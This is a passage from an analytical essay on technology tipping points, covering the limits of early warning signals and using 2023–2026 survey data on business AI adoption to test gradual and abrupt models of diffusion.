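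Some transitions give no such warning. When a new law or an epidemic suddenly changes behaviour, the gain may not have been rising beforehand. A stable system can also reach critical mass through an unlikely series of chance events, as in Macy and Evtushenko's accidental takeoffs.

The signals can also appear when no transition is coming. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always produce them but never have a critical transition. In a market, the variance of sales might rise simply because companies have started running larger promotions at irregular intervals.

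### Signals found after the fact

Researchers often test warning signals on historical records of systems known to have changed abruptly. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor’s Fallacy*, showed why this is misleading. They simulated systems not approaching a tipping point and picked out the runs in which an abrupt change happened by chance. The usual statistics gave false alarms more often in these runs. A system has to drift away from its usual level before it can change abruptly by chance, and in a short record that drift can look like slow recovery and rising variance.

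The prosecutor's fallacy here is to confuse the chance of seeing a signal before a transition with the chance of a transition after a signal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets are about to tip, and a warning signal appears in 80 percent of those and in 10 percent of the others. The signal will appear in 16 markets that are about to tip and 98 that are not, so a market with the signal has only a 14 percent chance of tipping. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings noted that researchers who propose such methods rarely state how often the methods should be expected to be wrong.

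Human reactions may make the signals even less useful. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* modelled old-growth forests in Oregon together with people's attitudes towards conservation. In the model, people's responses could weaken the signals, and the same signals could come before either a collapse of the forest or a shift towards protecting it.

The study of electric cars in 32 countries found warning signs in past data on conventional cars' market share, so it does not show that anyone could have used them to predict the transition. A convincing test would require publishing warnings for many markets before anyone knows which will tip, then counting the false alarms as well as the successes.

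### What forecasters can still say

Forecasters who can't predict when a cascade will happen may still be able to estimate how vulnerable a market is to one. They can survey people anonymously about how many others would have to adopt a technology before they would adopt it themselves. A company can also offer temporary discounts and measure how long the effect of each one lasts. If the extra sales fade more slowly each time, the feedback between buyers may be getting stronger. Both methods are imperfect, but they can be used before the market tips.

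Forecasters can turn such estimates into a range of dates. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year to start a cascade, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The cascade then has a slightly better than even chance of starting within seven years, but a 5 percent chance of taking more than 28. If each attempt's chance of success rises to 30 percent, the cascade will probably start within two years and has only a 6 percent chance of taking more than eight. More frequent attempts also shorten the wait. Granovetter suggested that American cities with larger Black populations may have had more riots in the 1960s simply because more incidents occurred there that could have started one.

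The record for household products suggests that their takeoffs are more regular than this. If products had the same chance of taking off every year and took an average of six years to do so, even the best single forecast made at launch would be wrong by almost four years on average. Golder and Tellis's expected error was about half that, although they studied only products that did take off. Prices and a product's age therefore seem to help predict when it will take off.

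## Generative AI as a test of the three views

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, became widely available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Adoption is still rising, so nobody can yet choose an explanation to fit the outcome. Several groups have also published dated forecasts, which anyone can check against new figures.

### A jump that came from a question

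The main official figures for American firms come from the Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of them said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. The think tank EIG puts the share at 10 percent in September 2025 and 17.3 percent that November. On a chart, the jump between those two months looks like a tipping point. If that jump were real, the odds that a business used AI would have grown as much in about two months as they previously had in fourteen.

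But the Bureau had changed its question. Until that autumn, it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began to ask about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could correctly answer no in September and yes in November. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to this change. It cites as evidence that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production.

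A little of the increase was probably real. A government shutdown stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that adoption had been growing by 4.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, growth during the gap would account for about half a point of the apparent rise of more than seven points.

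Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share reached 24.6 percent under the new wording in early October 2026. The Bureau then changed the question again. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes how an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" from October 19. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name caused no obvious break. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure of their answer rose to 13.9 percent, though nobody has shown that the new name was the reason. About a quarter of American businesses therefore used AI by late 2026, and the exact figure depends on how the Bureau asks.

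### How fast the share is rising

Rewording the question in 2025 raised the level of the series but hardly changed its growth rate. Under the old wording, the odds that a business used AI rose 2.9-fold in two years, a logistic growth rate of about 0.53 a year. Under the new wording, they rose by 56 percent between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, a rate of about 0.50. If that rate holds and every business eventually adopts AI, the share using it will take almost nine years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, about as long as hybrid corn took in Georgia.

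There are signs of acceleration within that steady average. The Bureau surveys each business in its sample once every twelve weeks, so an average of six consecutive surveys covers the whole sample once.

| Surveys covering | Average share using AI | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 3, 2025 to Jan 25, 2026 | 17.9% | |
| Jan 26 to Apr 19 | 18.9% | 1.07 |
| Apr 20 to Jul 12 | 20.8% | 1.12 |
| Jul 13 to Oct 4 | 23.3% | 1.16 |

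By Young's test, the factor in the last column cannot rise if firms adopt only through contagion. It rose twice, so contagion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The pattern fits a threshold model, but it also fits a model in which firms decide independently, because AI products improved during the year and a better product has the same effect on adoption as a lower price.

The evidence is also thin. The share can move by more than a point between surveys by chance, as when it fell from 18.9 to 17.5 percent early in 2026. The Bureau switched to a new sample at the end of July, so the last row describes different businesses from the first three. Poleg found an earlier acceleration in the old series, from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 25, 2024, but the Bureau had started another new sample on August 12. Poleg also estimated the date of the break from the data and describes it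 as exploratory.

### Many users, little use

Other estimates of AI use among firms are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026, according to an index from Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The St. Louis Fed economists attribute much of the difference from the Census figures to how such surveys weight their answers.

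Many employees use AI at work, but most do not use it daily. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, published in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but 16 percent said they used it daily. In a separate survey cited by Poleg, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from about three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten by mid-2026.

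Depth of adoption is much lower. In the study by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but executives averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that the share of workers using AI was at least a fifth in more than 80 percent of occupations and on more than 40 percent of job tasks, but at least half in only 40 percent of occupations and on less than 3 percent of tasks.

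The effects on firms are smaller still. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Most of the reported gains were small (Estrada, 2026, *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?*). In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their total employment, and 95.7 percent said the same two years later. American factories similarly ran on electric motors for years before most of the gains arrived.

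### Ninety percent of the code at one company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed far more quickly. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

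If that estimate is right, the odds that Claude led a piece of this work rose about 35-fold or more in six months. On a logistic curve, that pace would take a technology from 10 to 90 percent in a little over seven months. The Census figures count businesses that use AI at all, while Anthropic estimated how much of one kind of work AI leads. The two rates are therefore not strictly comparable, but they suggest that AI use can deepen quickly inside one organisation while spreading slowly across an economy.

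Even a rise this steep can happen without a cascade. In the falling-cost model, adoption is abrupt when people value a technology about equally, and Anthropic's engineers do similar work with the same tools. They all get access to a new AI model at once. If it is good enough for one team's research, it may be good enough for most of the other teams, and they can start using it without waiting for each other.

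Anthropic has advantages in adopting AI that few other organisations share. Much of its work is code, which AI can write and a computer can often test immediately. Its staff know the models unusually well and can use new ones before the public. The company also has a commercial interest in relying on Claude and in reporting that it does. A hospital, by contrast, has to check an AI's advice against patients' records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

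AI use varies widely between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI in spring 2026, compared with about 14 percent in retail. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) likewise found very aggressive adoption among large technology companies and slow but accelerating adoption elsewhere. Anthropic's use of AI may show what other firms will do once AI suits their work as well as it suits programming, but it can't show when that will happen.

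### What firms and experts expected

The Census Bureau also regularly asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison of these expectations with later use by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. The latest figure for use was 25.0 percent, 2.3 points above the 22.7 percent that firms had predicted six months earlier. Use in early May had been 19.5 percent, so firms expected a rise of about 3 points and the actual rise was 5.5.

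The businesses' prediction was still slightly more accurate than a straight-line extension of the trend from November 2025 to early May, which would have given about 22 percent. This comparison covers only one period, and the Bureau changed its sample in between, so the businesses that answered in November were not those that had made the prediction. In the latest survey, 28.2 percent of businesses expected to use AI within six months. If they are wrong by the same amount again, the share in spring 2027 will be about 30 percent.

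Observers who announced a plateau did worse. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that the Ramp index seemed to have stopped rising at 41 percent, but it later passed 50. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which adoption by large companies appeared to be falling, from about 14 to 12 percent. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the share of large companies using AI under the broader question had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 40 percent in October. Curves fitted to early sales of consumer products also tend to level off too soon, and a few flat months can lead observers to make the same mistake.

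The most detailed long-range forecast is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which asked 339 experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist. The median expert expected 18 percent in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction market, also gives the panel's forecasts for earlier years, 4 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027.

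These forecasts are hard to score because the estimate they started from was later revised. The panel saw an estimate that AI assisted 2 percent of hours, but the economists who produced it later gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1. At the midpoint, AI use had already reached the panel's 2025 level before the panel met. If the experts were predicting ninefold growth, from 2 to 18 percent, rather than a specific final level, the same growth from 4.1 percent would give 37 percent in 2030. Future panels could avoid this problem by forecasting growth as well as the final level.

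The experts' median forecast rises smoothly from 4 to 8 to 18 percent, but individual experts may still have expected a jump. If half of them expected a sudden change and each chose a different year, the median would still rise gradually. On average they gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress and 28 percent to one in which progress nearly stops. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to have more modest effects over three years, raising productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. Researchers can check those predictions from about the start of 2029.

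### The case that organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but companies still have to test them on patients in clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

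The figures so far mostly fit this argument. Adoption has spread steadily, but use is shallow, and nearly all firms report no effect on employment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also found smaller effects in the wider economy than in experiments, and suggests that firms need to reorganise and invest before they can get the full benefit.

But slow effects so far are weaker evidence about the future, because most of these figures describe people using AI as an assistant for parts of their jobs. If an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, can do the whole job, a firm may not have to redesign the work around it. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI performs far worse on open-ended work than on tasks that are easy to check. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

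### The case for an abrupt shift

The argument for a sudden change begins with reliability. Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent completes each one correctly with probability p, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance that it completes the whole job is

p¹⁰

If an AI assistant has a 90 percent chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, and errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly 35 percent of the time, and a person has to check everything. If the chance per step rises to 99 percent, it completes the task correctly 90 percent of the time. Gradual improvement in each step can therefore turn an unreliable assistant into a usable replacement suddenly. Lamberson and Page would call this a contextual tip, because a smooth change in one variable produces a jump in another.

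Jobs differ in length, though. Suppose an agent starts with a 10 percent chance of error at each step and the chance halves every year. It will complete 90 percent of ten-step jobs after a little over three years, of thirty-step jobs after almost five, and of hundred-step jobs after six and a half. Each kind of job could therefore change abruptly while the economy changed over many years. The economy would change abruptly only if a new generation of agents made it possible to automate many kinds of job at once, for instance by learning to notice and correct their own mistakes.

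Competition could bring firms' adoption dates closer together. If one freight broker uses AI agents to cut its costs by 20 percent and lowers its prices accordingly, rivals with a profit margin of 5 percent cannot match those prices without cutting their own costs. They have to adopt whether or not they are ready, so their thresholds may be as low as one competitor. New firms add to the pressure because they can organise themselves around agents from the start.

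Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, believe such a shift has begun. Estrada reports that they told investors that on January 1, 2026, the world had entered the "Singularity", a point when AI drives change faster than people can keep up. New customer sign-ups at Stripe had risen 50 percent in a year, its largest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 also earned 50 percent more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage. These figures are signs of faster business creation, but Estrada notes that they do not establish how much of it AI caused.

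They also give little evidence of whether established firms feel forced to follow. In the simulation by Almirall and colleagues, a cascade occurred only when digital firms did far better than traditional ones. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. As long as AI makes so little visible difference, the firms using it put little pressure on their rivals. That could change quickly, because agents have improved since the survey was published in February 2026.

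A recession could also force many firms to change at once. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). On this view, firms learn to do without some of their workers while business is good, but dismiss them only when sales fall. By November 2026, the expected wave of layoffs had not come, and Goldman considered it delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*).

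Announced layoffs do not look like a cascade so far. According to Lichtenberg, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. If layoffs at one firm were prompting layoffs at its competitors, the number should not have fallen by 97 percent in five months. But employers choose which reason to give for job cuts, and these counts exclude jobs that firms don't refill after people leave.

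### Data that could tell the views apart

The Census Bureau surveys the same businesses every twelve weeks for a year, so researchers with access to individual answers could see whether firms adopt AI soon after their direct competitors do. They would have to separate the effect of competition from the effect of events that reach every firm, such as the release of a better model. They could do this by studying a multinational company that orders all its branches to start using AI agents on the same date, since the order wouldn't depend on local conditions. If the branches' local rivals then adopted sooner than similar firms elsewhere, that would support the cascade view.

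Researchers also need to measure regularly the share of work that firms do with AI. If reorganisation within firms sets the pace of adoption, firms that started using AI in 2023 should now do more of their work with it than similar firms that started in 2026, and the share should grow with experience. If AI's ability sets the pace, both groups should increase their use at about the same time, soon after a model becomes good enough for their work. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI cannot distinguish these patterns.

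In the next recession, economists could compare firms in the same industry whose sales fall by different amounts. If the outside-push view is right, the harder-hit firms will replace more work with AI, even if they used it no more than the others before the recession. If the less-affected firms soon do the same, competition is probably spreading the change.

Firms that stop using AI would provide evidence on hysteresis. Mousicos cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilot projects rose from 17 to 42 percent in a year. But a pilot is easy to give up because the old way of working is still in place. A large price increase after firms had reorganised around agents would be a better test. If they kept paying because they no longer had the staff or skills to do the work themselves, the change would have become hard to reverse, whether or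 not it had passed a critical mass.
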